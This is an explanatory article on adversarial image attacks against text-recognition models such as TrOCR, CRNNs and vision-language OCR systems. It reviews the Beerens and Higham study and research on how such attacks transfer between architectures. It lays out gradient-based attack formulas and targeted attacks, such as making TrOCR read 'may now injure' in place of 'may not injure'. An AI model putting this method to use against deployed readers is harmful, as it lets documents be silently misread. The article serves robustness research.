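# Adversarial attacks on text-recognition transformers and vision-language models: when they transfer to other architectures

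## How transformers read text from images, and how attacks on them work

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts images of printed or handwritten text into text that a computer can search and edit. Many current OCR systems are transformers, neural networks built around attention, an operation that lets each part of an input draw information from every other part. An adversarial attack on such a system makes small, deliberate changes to an image's pixels so that the system outputs the wrong words but a person notices nothing. *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* (Beerens and Higham, 2023) showed that TrOCR, a transformer that reads lines of handwriting, is vulnerable to such attacks.

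TrOCR combines the kind of encoder used in image classifiers with a decoder similar to those in language models. Document readers, speech recognisers and vision-language models (which take images and text and answer in text) often combine the two as well. A weakness in TrOCR might therefore come from one of these parts and also affect other models that use it, or it might be specific to TrOCR. Telling which requires some knowledge of what the parts do and how attackers compute their alterations.

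### One line of handwriting through TrOCR

Minghao Li and colleagues introduced the model in *TrOCR* (2021). It joins two pretrained transformers. The encoder, trained on images, turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, and the decoder, trained on text, writes the output. The model reads one cropped line at a time, so another program has to cut a page into lines first. An example is the line "A robot may not injure a human being", which Beerens wrote by hand and scanned.

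TrOCR first resizes the line to a square of 384 × 384 pixels, whatever its original shape, and cuts the square into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. That makes 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total, the figure given in *Extending TrOCR for Text Localization-Free OCR of Full-Page Scanned Receipt Images* (2022). Resizing makes the characters in a long line much narrower. This line has 36 characters including spaces, so if it fills the width, each character averages fewer than 11 pixels across, and one patch covers about a character and a half. A linear layer then converts each patch into a vector, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position, because attention alone does not account for order.

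The encoder passes the 576 vectors through a stack of layers, each of which applies self-attention. From every patch vector a layer computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. The weight that patch i gives to patch j depends on how well the query of i matches the key of j:

weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The new vector for patch i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. A small network then processes each new vector, and the next layer repeats the procedure. A change to the pixels of one patch can therefore affect the vector for any other patch from the first layer onward.

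The decoder writes text in tokens, which here are words or fragments of words, and begins with a special token that marks the start. At each step it applies self-attention to the tokens written so far, then cross-attention, which uses the same formula but takes its queries from the text and its keys and values from the encoder's patch vectors. The image affects the output only through cross-attention. The decoder then computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The simplest procedure adds the token with the highest logit to the text and repeats. Beam search, which TrOCR can also use, keeps several candidate texts and picks the best at the end. Decoding stops when the decoder produces an end token or reaches a length limit. After "A robot may", the choice of the next token depends both on the image and on what the decoder learned about English from text alone, and a wrong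 token becomes part of the context for every later one.

TrOCR comes in three sizes, with 62, 334 and 558 million parameters. The smallest takes its encoder from DeiT, an image classifier, and its decoder from MiniLM, a compact language model. The larger two take their encoders from BEiT, an image transformer trained to fill in hidden patches, and their decoders from RoBERTa, a language model.

### An older design and a newer one

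Before transformers, a common design for reading text combined convolutional and recurrent layers. *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network for Image-based Sequence Recognition* (Shi, Bai and Yao, 2015) described the best-known version, the convolutional recurrent neural network (CRNN). The CRNN scales the image of a text line to a fixed height and passes it through convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image and so respond to local regions. It then divides the result into columns from left to right, each describing a vertical strip of the image. Two recurrent layers carry information along the columns in both directions. For each column, the network then outputs a probability for every character and for a "blank".

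There are usually more columns than characters, and nobody marks in the training data which column belongs to which letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) solves this with a rule for collapsing strings: merge repeated characters, then delete the blanks. With a hyphen for the blank, "--hh-e-l-ll-oo--" collapses to "hello"; the blank between the two runs of "l" is what preserves the double letter. The probability of a text is the sum over every column-by-column string π that collapses to it:

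p(text | image) = Σ over π of [ y₁(π₁) · y₂(π₂) · … · y_T(π_T) ]

where y_t(k) is the probability of label k at column t and T is the number of columns. Training raises this probability for the correct text.

CRNN does not use the characters it has already output to predict the next one. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, count this as a defect because the CTC objective treats the outputs as independent and leaves out knowledge of language. This design also limits how long the output can become under attack. Collapsing can only shorten a string, so a CRNN cannot output more characters than it has columns, whereas TrOCR can keep generating until it reaches its length limit.

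Vision-language models, by contrast, have a much larger language part. A vision encoder, usually a transformer over patches, turns the image into vectors. A connector, often just one or two layers, converts these into vectors that a language model can use. The language model usually receives these "vision tokens" in the same sequence as the words of the user's prompt, and its ordinary self-attention covers both, with no separate cross-attention. DeepSeek-OCR, the system that Sun and colleagues attacked, takes a whole page, compresses what would be thousands of text tokens into hundreds of vision tokens, and writes out the page as formatted text. *DTrOCR* (Fujitake, 2023) describes an intermediate design that drops the separate encoder and uses a pretrained language-model decoder to read the image directly.

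| Pair of designs | Parts in common | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| TrOCR and CRNN | No type of layer that defines either design; both read one cropped line | Attention against convolution and recurrence; token-by-token writing against CTC |
| TrOCR and a vision-language model | Usually a transformer encoder over patches; a transformer that writes token by token | Cross-attention against a connector; the vision-language model also takes a prompt |
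| CRNN and a vision-language model | Usually none, though some vision encoders include convolutional layers | Nearly everything between pixels and text |

Two models that share an encoder may use the same type of encoder, each with its own weights, or they may contain the same trained encoder, copied from one public release. An attack computed on the encoder is much more likely to transfer when the weights are identical, and experiments on "shared architecture" do not always distinguish the two cases.

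### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, define an adversarial example as an input with a small, deliberately worst-case change that makes a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. "Small" needs a number, and the perturbation budget supplies it: the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated norm. If δ is the list of changes to the pixels, the two usual norms are

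L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

The L2 and L∞ norms can rank the same changes very differently. In a greyscale image of 384 × 384 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), turning one black pixel white has an L2 size of 1 and an L∞ size of 1. Shifting all 147,456 pixels by 1/384 also has an L2 size of 1, but its L∞ size is about 0.0026, which is less than one step of an 8-bit image. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that neither norm measures visibility exactly. Perturbation sizes from different papers are also hard to compare directly. The benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, allows an L∞ change of 16/255 per pixel, while Beerens and Higham state the L2 size of a perturbation as a fraction of the L2 size of the image.

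An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, as when Beerens and Higham made TrOCR read "A robot may now injure a human being". In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither weights nor gradients. Some black-box attackers query the model and learn from its answers; Sun and colleagues used only the returned text. Others compute the attack on a model they control, called the source model or surrogate, and then try the finished image on the target model. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses the strict version of this set-up, in which the attacker doesn't query the target model while preparing the image. Despite the name, an attack on a target model can be untargeted.

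### Computing the perturbation

Most experiments on these models are based on a few algorithms first developed for image classifiers. Below, x is the clean image, y is the correct answer, and L is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, which maximises a linear approximation of the loss within an L∞ budget of ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the correct answer y with the desired one and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes are enough. If the model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the changes all push the output in the same direction and shift it by ε ·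 m · n. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the budget per pixel stays fixed.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size α:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) )

The projection Π moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it, so PGD searches for the highest loss within the budget, correcting its direction at each step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images from two small datasets. The runs ended in different places with very similar losses. The researchers took this as a sign that an attacker who uses only gradients will rarely find a much higher loss, which is why PGD became a standard test.

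Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the most damage; the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen answer t. In its L2 form it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of answer i. With κ = 0, f falls to zero once t has the highest logit, and after that only the size of δ matters. The constant c balances the two terms, and Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest value that still succeeds. With a larger κ, the logit of t must exceed all others by a margin. This requires a larger change to the image but can help the attack transfer, because an image that barely fools one model may not fool another. Carlini and Wagner used such high-confidence examples to transfer attacks from an ordinary network to one that its designers had hardened.

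A text-recognition model predicts a sequence of tokens instead of a single label, so attacks designed for classifiers need a small change. For FGSM, Beerens and Higham sum the losses of all the tokens in the line. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, they sum a version of f over the token positions. Each sum is a single number whose gradient can be backpropagated through the decoder and encoder to the pixels.

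### Measuring the damage

The usual measure for text readers is the character error rate (CER). One counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the correct text and, as in *Impact of Ground Truth Quality on Handwriting Recognition* (2023), divides by the number of characters in the correct text:

CER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / length of correct text

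The CER can exceed 1 because a model can output more characters than the image contains. Suppose a line has 10 characters and the model outputs 19, of which 6 are right, 4 are wrong and 9 are surplus. Correcting it takes 4 substitutions and 9 deletions, so the CER is 13/10 = 1.3. A very high CER therefore often reflects extra output as much as misread characters. CER also doesn't measure how much an error changes the meaning. Changing "not" to "now" in the robot sentence reverses its meaning, but only one character in 36 is wrong, so the CER is about 0.03.

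For targeted attacks, and for classifiers generally, researchers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal. The rate depends on which inputs are counted. Wang and colleagues count every attacked image that the target model gets wrong, while *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the model got right before the attack. If a model misjudges 20 of 100 clean images, and the attack leaves those 20 wrong and causes 8 more errors, the first method gives 28% and the second gives 8 out of 80, or 10%.

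When a model outputs free text, the attack success rate also depends on how wrong the output must be to count. Sun and colleagues compared DeepSeek-OCR's output before and after the attack, on a scale where 1 means identical, and counted the attack as successful only if the similarity was 0.05 or less. None of the nine pages in their pilot met that threshold. Their most dramatic case, a demonstration page outside the pilot, would also have missed it with a similarity of 0.0571, even though its output grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411. A success rate of zero here therefore doesn't mean the output was still usable.

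### What it can mean for a vulnerability to generalise

Papers use "transfer" and "generalise" for at least three findings, and the evidence for one of them often gets read as evidence for another.

Example transfer means that the same altered input also fools the target model. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that one adversarial example often misleads classifiers with different architectures or different training data. The success rate varies widely. Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, with a repeated form of FGSM that amounts to PGD started from the clean image. The attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on ResNet-50 and 7.5% of the time when they gave the same images to a vision transformer. Because they count every error, some of that 7.5% may be mistakes the transformer would have made without the attack. Single-step FGSM was less successful on ResNet-50,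 at 49.2%, but more successful on the transformer, at 11.9%. From here on, "transfer" without a qualifier means example transfer, the only one of the three kinds that lets an attacker harm a model without prior access to it.

Method transfer means that an attack algorithm that works on one model also works on another when rerun on it. Beerens and Higham successfully attacked TrOCR with FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and other methods from image classification. They computed every perturbation from TrOCR's own gradients, so the result does not show whether an image made to fool a classifier would also fool TrOCR, or the reverse. Method transfer is also weak evidence that two models share a flaw, because an undefended network seldom resists an attacker who has its weights. Goodfellow and colleagues found early on that FGSM worked against a wide variety of models.

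Shared failure means that two models go wrong in the same way under attack, whatever input causes it. Under a strong perturbation, TrOCR wrote part of the alphabet and then kept repeating "k /". DeepSeek-OCR also repeated itself on the demonstration page with the overlong output. The images, attack algorithms and models were all different, and no one tried an image from one system on the other. The repetition may come from generating text token by token, which both models do, but the evidence so far is one illustrated line and one illustrated page.

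## The attack on TrOCR and what it left untested

Most of the evidence that small pixel changes can mislead TrOCR comes from one study, by Beerens and Higham, which *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* accepted in January 2026. Earlier, *What Machines See Is Not What They Get* described attacks on models that read text in photographs as a sequence of characters, and *When Vision Fails* (2023) described how diacritics in printed text mislead TrOCR. Beerens and Higham, whose preprint appeared in November 2023, instead changed the pixels in images of handwriting by amounts too small to see. They concluded that TrOCR's weaknesses come from its components. If so, other models with the same components should have them too.

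### From one label to a line of text

An image classifier produces one list of logits per image, whereas TrOCR produces one for every token it writes. Beerens and Higham treat TrOCR's lists as the rows of a matrix Z, where Z(i, k) is the logit of vocabulary entry k at position i in the text. Each new token adds a row and leaves the earlier rows unchanged, so the final matrix contains the logits for every token in the output.

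An attacker with the model's weights can compute how any of these logits responds to the pixels. But choosing the highest logit is a discrete step, so no gradient passes through it, and the gradient for row i is computed with the earlier tokens held fixed. If the attack changes an early token, the model computes the later rows from a different context than the one used for the gradient.

Beerens and Higham compute the Carlini-Wagner penalty, the lead of the strongest rival over the wanted answer, at every position and add up the results. If tᵢ is the token the attacker wants at position i, the targeted version is

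f(x′) = Σ over i of max( 0, max over k ≠ tᵢ of Z(i, k) − Z(i, tᵢ) )

Suppose the attacker wants "now" instead of "not" in "A robot may not injure a human being", and that each word is one token. If the right token already ranks highest at every other position, those positions add nothing to f, which then equals the lead of "not" over "now". Changing pixels to close that gap may also change another word, such as "injure" to "injured". The penalty at that position then rises above zero, and the next steps have to correct it. The attack succeeded on this line.

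In the untargeted version, yᵢ is the token that TrOCR wrote for the clean image:

f(x′) = Σ over i of max( 0, Z(i, yᵢ) − max over k ≠ yᵢ of Z(i, k) )

Each term falls to zero once any other token scores higher than the original one, so the attack gains nothing from worsening the error at that position further.

DeepFool, an untargeted attack on classifiers, treats the logits as linear functions of the pixels around the current image and changes the image just enough for another label to score highest. The distance to a rival label is the gap between its logit and the current label's, divided by the L2 norm of the gap's gradient. For TrOCR, Beerens and Higham compute one such step for each token in the line and add the steps together. They considered only the second-ranked token as a rival because it was almost always the nearest, and a single round was enough. However, a step that changes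 one token may partly undo the step for another.

The remaining attack is based on backward error, a concept from numerical analysis that means the smallest change to a problem's input that would make a given answer exactly right. Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial ink*, had tested it on networks that classify single handwritten digits. For these networks, a solver finds the smallest change that gives the target label a higher logit than the other nine, assuming the logits respond linearly. The attack takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the gradients and solves again.

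The TrOCR version imposes fewer conditions. It requires only that the wanted token score higher than the current one at each position where the text should change. This saves a lot of gradient computation, but a third token can score highest instead, or neighbouring words can change, without violating any condition. Beerens and Higham ran five rounds with large steps, whereas the digit attacks had performed best with about 30 rounds of small steps.

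### What the attacks achieved

Beerens and Higham attacked the smallest TrOCR, using its weights, on the 1,861 test images of IAM, a database of English handwriting. The test images come from 128 writers. To compare untargeted attacks at equal sizes, they rescaled each finished perturbation δ to a fraction ε of the image's own L2 size:

x′ = x + ε · (‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂) · δ

The attack on TrOCR used 100 values of ε, from 0 to 0.0099. Pixel values never exceed 1, so the root-mean-square change per pixel never exceeds ε. Even at the largest ε, the average change is at most about 2.5 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Wang and colleagues' transfer benchmark allows changes of up to 16 steps at every pixel.

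The mean CER rose above 100% while the changes were still invisible. *TrOCR* reports a CER of 4.22% for this model on clean handwriting. That figure comes from 2,915 IAM lines, a different selection from the one Beerens and Higham used, and from beam search with ten candidates, whereas they took the highest logit at each step. The gap is far too large for these differences to explain.

| Attack | How far it ran | Untargeted result | Targeted success |
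|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step | Strongest at larger sizes | 8.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Up to 30 steps untargeted, 50 targeted | Strongest at small sizes | 25.7% |
| DeepFool | One round, second-ranked token only | Weakest at every size | Untargeted only |
| Backward error | Five rounds | Not tried | 8.4% |

Beerens and Higham attribute the ranking of the untargeted attacks to what each one optimises. The Carlini-Wagner penalty stops at the first change of token, even if the new token shares most of its letters with the correct one. This makes the attack efficient at small perturbation sizes but limits it at large ones. FGSM follows the training loss, which keeps growing as the correct token becomes less likely, so it also makes similar tokens less likely. It overtook Carlini-Wagner only once the CER had passed 1, where most further errors are insertions. Its advantage at larger sizes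 therefore comes largely from making TrOCR output more surplus text.

One attacked line read '"The Thetans," he said, "are presumably here to'. With a Carlini-Wagner perturbation of ε = 0.001, "Thetans" became "Rhetau" and "are" became "one", both plausible misreadings of the handwriting. At 0.01, the words no longer matched the image but still made some sense together, which may reflect patterns of English the decoder had learned. At 0.1, where the perturbation is visible, TrOCR output a loop of single letters. The CER was lower than at 0.01 because the loop inserted fewer characters.

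The comparison does not include random noise of the same size. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, report that image classifiers typically withstand random changes much better than changes computed from gradients. The same probably holds for TrOCR, but without that baseline one cannot tell how much of the damage random noise would also have caused.

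A targeted attack counted as successful only if the whole output matched the target text, with a CER of 0. Carlini-Wagner succeeded on 25.7% of images, or about 478 of 1,861. The difference between FGSM and backward error, 0.1 percentage points, is about two images. The scoring favoured these two weaker attacks, because Beerens and Higham rescaled their perturbations to 130 sizes and counted a success if any size worked. Carlini-Wagner was tested only once per image, at the size the algorithm produced, because rescaling made its perturbations fail.

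The successful Carlini-Wagner perturbations were larger than those of the other two attacks, close to ε = 0.003. Beerens and Higham attribute this to the attack's random starting perturbation. They raised it from 0.00002 per pixel in the untargeted attack to 0.002 because a larger start produced more successes, but the algorithm is poor at shrinking it again. On a mostly white page, 0.002 per pixel gives an ε of roughly 0.002, so a smaller perturbation might also work. The perturbations change pixels by less than one step of an 8-bit image on average, so saving the image as an ordinary file would erase many of the changes and enlarge others. The experiments do not cover images that have been saved, or printed and scanned again.

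### The tenth most likely token

For each image, Beerens and Higham picked a random position in the text and tried to replace its token with the one that had the tenth-highest logit there. They considered this a fair comparison because targets of the same rank would typically be equally difficult. But rank is only a rough guide to difficulty, because the gap between the highest logit and the tenth may be much smaller where the writing is ambiguous than where it is clear. The size of the perturbation needed also depends on how strongly the pixels affect that gap, as in DeepFool's formula.

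In Beerens and Higham's earlier digit experiments, the choice of target mattered a great deal. For images of a 4, the label that took the smallest change to reach was 9 in 64% of cases and never 5. An equivalent attack on TrOCR would let the attacker choose both the position and the new token. DeepFool's tendency toward the second-ranked token suggests that such an attacker would succeed more than 25.7% of the time.

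An attacker who needs a particular word may do worse. The tenth-ranked token can be a useless fragment or misspelling, while the word that would change a contract or a prescription may rank in the thousands. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) describes attacks with a more practical aim, which is to replace words with their opposites. Changing "not" to "now" in the robot sentence also reverses its meaning, but Beerens and Higham chose both the sentence and the target, and the two words differ by only one letter. The example shows that an attack can reverse a sentence's meaning, but not how often such attacks would work.

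To succeed, the attack must also leave the rest of the line unchanged. If the new token comes early, the decoder must still produce the original words after it, even though their context has changed. Some of the 74.3% of attacks that failed may have changed the chosen token as planned but also changed another. The success rate doesn't distinguish these cases from complete failures, though an attacker who only wanted to alter an amount or a name might not mind a spelling mistake elsewhere.

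### Whether TrOCR inherited the weakness

Beerens and Higham conclude that TrOCR "inherits the vulnerabilities of the components". Their experiments show that TrOCR is vulnerable, but not where the vulnerability comes from. They attacked one model, with full access to its weights, on one dataset. They did not attack DeiT or MiniLM, the sources of its encoder and decoder, and they ran no transfer test. The results also do not locate the failure within TrOCR, because each gradient runs through the whole model. The encoder may have produced badly distorted vectors, or the decoder may have produced the wrong text from vectors that were nearly right.

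TrOCR may not simply inherit DeiT's weaknesses, because its later training could have removed some of them or created new ones. DeiT learned to classify photographs. According to *TrOCR*, the designers then trained the combined model on 684 million printed lines, continued with 17.9 million handwritten lines for the handwriting version, and finished with 6,161 lines from IAM.

Earlier findings about attacks apply even less to the decoder. MiniLM was built as an encoder, without cross-attention, so TrOCR's designers copied the weights that fitted and gave the cross-attention layers random starting values. Those layers, the only path from the image to the text, therefore came from neither pretrained component. MiniLM also had not been trained to generate text token by token from an image. The known attacks on language models change words, whereas TrOCR's attacker can change only pixels. Beerens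 and Higham describe TrOCR as substantially different from both vision transformers and language models.

A model could also be vulnerable without inheriting a weakness from pretrained parts. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, where the correct label depends only on the hemisphere. The squares of a point's n coordinates sum to 1, so each averages 1/n, and the root-mean-square distance from the plane between the hemispheres is 1/√n. For a greyscale image of 384 × 384 pixels, n is 147,456 and this distance is 1/384, or about 0.0026. A change of that size can flip the label of a typical point, even if the classifier labels every point correctly. Handwriting images are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the similarity between this distance and the perturbation sizes that worked on TrOCR may be a coincidence. Still, TrOCR's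 weakness could come from the number of dimensions, in which case a model with no pretrained parts would have it too.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping one component and replacing the other. *TrOCR* compared suitable models before settling on a final design, pairing three encoders (DeiT, BEiT and the convolutional ResNet-50) with two sizes of RoBERTa decoder and training all six combinations on scanned receipts. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on whole words, ranged from 67.0% to 79.4%. If models inherit DeiT's weaknesses, the two that use it should fail on many of the same altered images despite their different decoders. A model without pretrained weights would be the natural control, but the one in *TrOCR* reached an F1 of only 38.2%, against 72.8% with pretrained weights, which leaves few correct readings for an attack to change.

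### Would larger versions be weaker?

Beerens and Higham chose the smallest TrOCR partly because it let them run more experiments. They also argued that smaller models are generally more resilient to attack, which would make their result a conservative estimate of how vulnerable the larger versions are. They cited three empirical studies and one theoretical study in support.

The theoretical study, which Higham co-wrote, concerns stealth attacks, in which someone tampers with a few of the model's weights so that it gives a chosen answer to one particular input and otherwise behaves as before. Bastounis and colleagues explain that these attacks rely on redundant neurons in large networks, which an attacker can replace unnoticed. A larger network has more such neurons, but we can infer little from this about how it responds to an altered image. The same survey also includes a theorem showing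 that a larger network can sometimes be more stable. For certain data, every accurate network of a given size must be vulnerable, while some larger network is both accurate and stable. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the stable one.

Depth gives the size argument some support. For a simple feed-forward network, the survey derives an upper limit on sensitivity by multiplying one factor per layer, so the limit can grow quickly with depth. The largest TrOCR has 24 encoder layers and the smallest has 12. But the limit describes the worst case, and a deep network can stay far below it. The digit experiments are evidence against a general rule. A convolutional network was harder to attack than two simpler networks when the attack could change any pixel, but the difference largely disappeared when the attack could change only the ink.

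Even a reliable rule relating model size to vulnerability would be hard to apply to TrOCR, because the smallest version also uses a different pretrained encoder and decoder from the other two. If an attack worked better on the largest version than on the smallest, the cause could be size or the pretraining of either component. The larger versions are probably vulnerable to white-box attacks too, as undefended networks usually are, but it is unknown whether they are more or less vulnerable than the smallest.

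### What inheritance would predict

Al-Hitawi and Gyöngyössy (2026) built a model for reading Hungarian handwriting that combines DeiT with PULI-BERT, a Hungarian language model. It shares only its encoder, DeiT, with the smallest version of TrOCR. If TrOCR's weakness comes from DeiT, an image altered to fool TrOCR should often cause errors in the Hungarian model too, provided both started from the same released weights. The two models would probably output different wrong words because their decoders differ, so untargeted attacks should transfer much better than targeted ones. Transfer should also weaken as training moves each model's encoder further from the original. An attack computed on DeiT alone should also cause errors in both models.

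A shared decoder gives little reason to expect adversarial examples to transfer between two models. The pixel changes exploit the gradients of one encoder and would probably do little harm through a different one. If the models inherit a weakness from the decoder, they should instead make the same kinds of mistake when attacked separately, such as writing fluent English unrelated to the image. The BEiT and ResNet-50 models with the same size of RoBERTa decoder would make a good test. If their mistakes were no more alike than those of models with unrelated decoders, the decoder would be an unlikely source of the weakness.

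Some models share only TrOCR's general design. Fujitake's DTrOCR, for example, has no separate encoder and starts from a different language model. A stricter test would use two models with TrOCR's exact layers, each trained from its own random starting weights. Neither would have weights copied from the other or from a common source, so if inherited weights are what make attacks transfer, attacks should transfer no better between these two models than between TrOCR and a CRNN. If they did transfer better, the cause would have to be the architecture or what both models had learned from similar data.

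## The case that different models share weaknesses because they learn the same features

TrOCR and a CRNN share none of their defining layers, but both learn to read from images of text lines. If an image altered to fool one also fooled the other, the most likely cause would be their training data. Models trained on similar data may learn the same patterns, including some that predict the right answer well but can be reversed by a tiny change to the pixels. An attack on such a pattern would work on every model that relies on it, regardless of architecture.

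### From blind spots to a shared direction

The idea goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They split MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained small networks on each. For each test image, they searched for the smallest change that made one network misread it, then tested the other networks on the altered images. Networks trained on the other half misread 5.1% to 8.2% of them, compared with about 2% of clean images. When the researchers increased the changes from about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, the error rate rose to between 22% and 50%. Random noise of that size caused errors on less than 3% of images.

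Two of the three networks had learned from the same half of the training images but had layers of different widths. At the larger perturbation size, each misread at least 96% of the adversarial images made for the other. Two networks with identical layers but different training images misread only 43% and 27% of each other's. In this small comparison, sharing training data mattered more than sharing a design, although at the smallest perturbation size the advantage appeared in only one direction.

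Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples fill broad regions of the input space. A sufficiently large change to an image raises a model's loss if it points even partly along the loss gradient, so two models with roughly similar gradients will fail on many of the same images. Goodfellow's group proposed that the gradients are similar because every network resembles the linear classifier one would learn from the same data. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples might resemble the rational numbers, extremely rare but close to every ordinary image, which would not explain why two networks have them in the same places.

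One experiment tested this idea by altering digits to fool a deep network and then showing them to two simpler models. When the deep network and a linear classifier both misread a digit, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A strongly nonlinear model chose the same wrong answer as the deep network in 54.3% of the cases where both erred. Random choice among the nine wrong digits would give about 11%, so even very different models tended to fail in the same way.

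The linear part of this account has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network as made up of regions, with linear behaviour inside each one. It found that the path from a clean image to its FGSM version crosses many regions, more than a path in a random direction does. Networks that are not nearly linear could still share weaknesses through their data, and later work took up this argument.

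### Learning from mislabelled images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robust if the correlation survives the worst change that the perturbation budget allows:

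E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps a classifier predict the correct label, but a small adversarial change to the input can make it misleading. In handwriting, the loop of an "e" is probably robust, whereas a faint pattern of grey along the edge of a stroke might not be. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using either.

The main experiment tests whether a model can learn anything from non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used PGD to alter each training image until an ordinary ResNet-50 assigned it to a chosen class. They then relabelled the image with that class. They used an L2 budget of 0.5, a typical change of about 2.3 of the 255 steps per colour value, so a dog relabelled "cat" still looks like a dog. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on clean photographs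 with correct labels. They repeated the procedure on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts larger photographs of animals into nine groups.

| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next class in a fixed order | 43.7% | 64.4% |

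Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet column is harder to judge because 118 of the 203 classes in its nine groups are dogs. If the test images keep those proportions, answering "dog" every time would score about 58%.

Shifting the labels in a fixed order makes the test stricter. Every picture of a dog now carries the same wrong label, so a classifier that learned from the visible dog would give that label to clean dogs too. On CIFAR-10, the new classifier made this mistake on 16.2% of clean images and answered correctly on 43.7%. When Ilyas and colleagues instead computed the perturbations on a classifier hardened against attack, 65.5% of answers followed the shifted labels and only 5.8% were correct. The perturbations from the ordinary classifier must therefore have contained real information about the class.

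Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that some of this information may be robust. Perturbations towards "cat" can add faint traces of visible cat features, and he attributed at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-label experiment to such traces. These traces are less likely to explain the fixed-order result, where much stronger visible features point to the wrong answer.

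To connect the experiment to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-order images made with ResNet-50. They also trained ordinary versions of the same five and attacked them with adversarial examples computed on ResNet-50. The better an architecture had learned from the mislabelled images, the more often the attacks transferred to its ordinary version. The same relationship held for targeted attacks. This would be expected if transfer depends on learning the same non-robust features, but five data points cannot rule out a role for architecture. An architecture might learn ResNet-50's patterns better because its design is similar. None of the five was a vision transformer, a design that first appeared in 2020.

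Not every adversarial example depends on a feature of the data. Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fool the model they were made for but do not transfer, and a classifier trained on them with the mislabelling procedure fails to learn. This supports the link between learnable patterns and transfer, but it also means that a successful white-box attack is not evidence of a shared feature. The perturbations that Beerens and Higham computed on TrOCR could be of either kind. To find out, one could alter handwritten lines until TrOCR reads a chosen wrong text, train a CRNN on those lines with the wrong text as the label, and test the CRNN on clean handwriting.

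### How much a shared direction is worth

Features are hard to observe directly, but gradients are easy to compute, and two models that rely on the same fragile pattern should have gradients that partly agree. Let g_S and g_T be the gradients of the source model's and the target model's loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker takes a step of L2 length e along the source gradient:

δ = e · g_S / ‖g_S‖₂

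Over a short enough distance the target's loss is close to linear, so it changes by the dot product of the step with the target's own gradient:

L_T(x + δ) − L_T(x) ≈ δ · g_T = e · ‖g_T‖₂ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knows g_T can follow it exactly, which makes cos θ equal to 1 and raises the loss by e · ‖g_T‖₂. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box damage that carries over.

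A colour image of 384 × 384 pixels contains 442,368 numbers. The cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√442,368, or about 0.0015. A measured cosine of 0.1 between two models' gradients would be about 66 times that size, far more than chance would produce, but the transferred step would raise the loss only a tenth as much as a white-box step of the same length. If the target's gradient has a norm of 2 and the step a length of 1, the white-box attack raises the loss by 2, the transferred attack by 0.2 and a random step by about 0.003. Matching the white-box attack would take a step ten times as long, and the linear approximation may fail over that distance.

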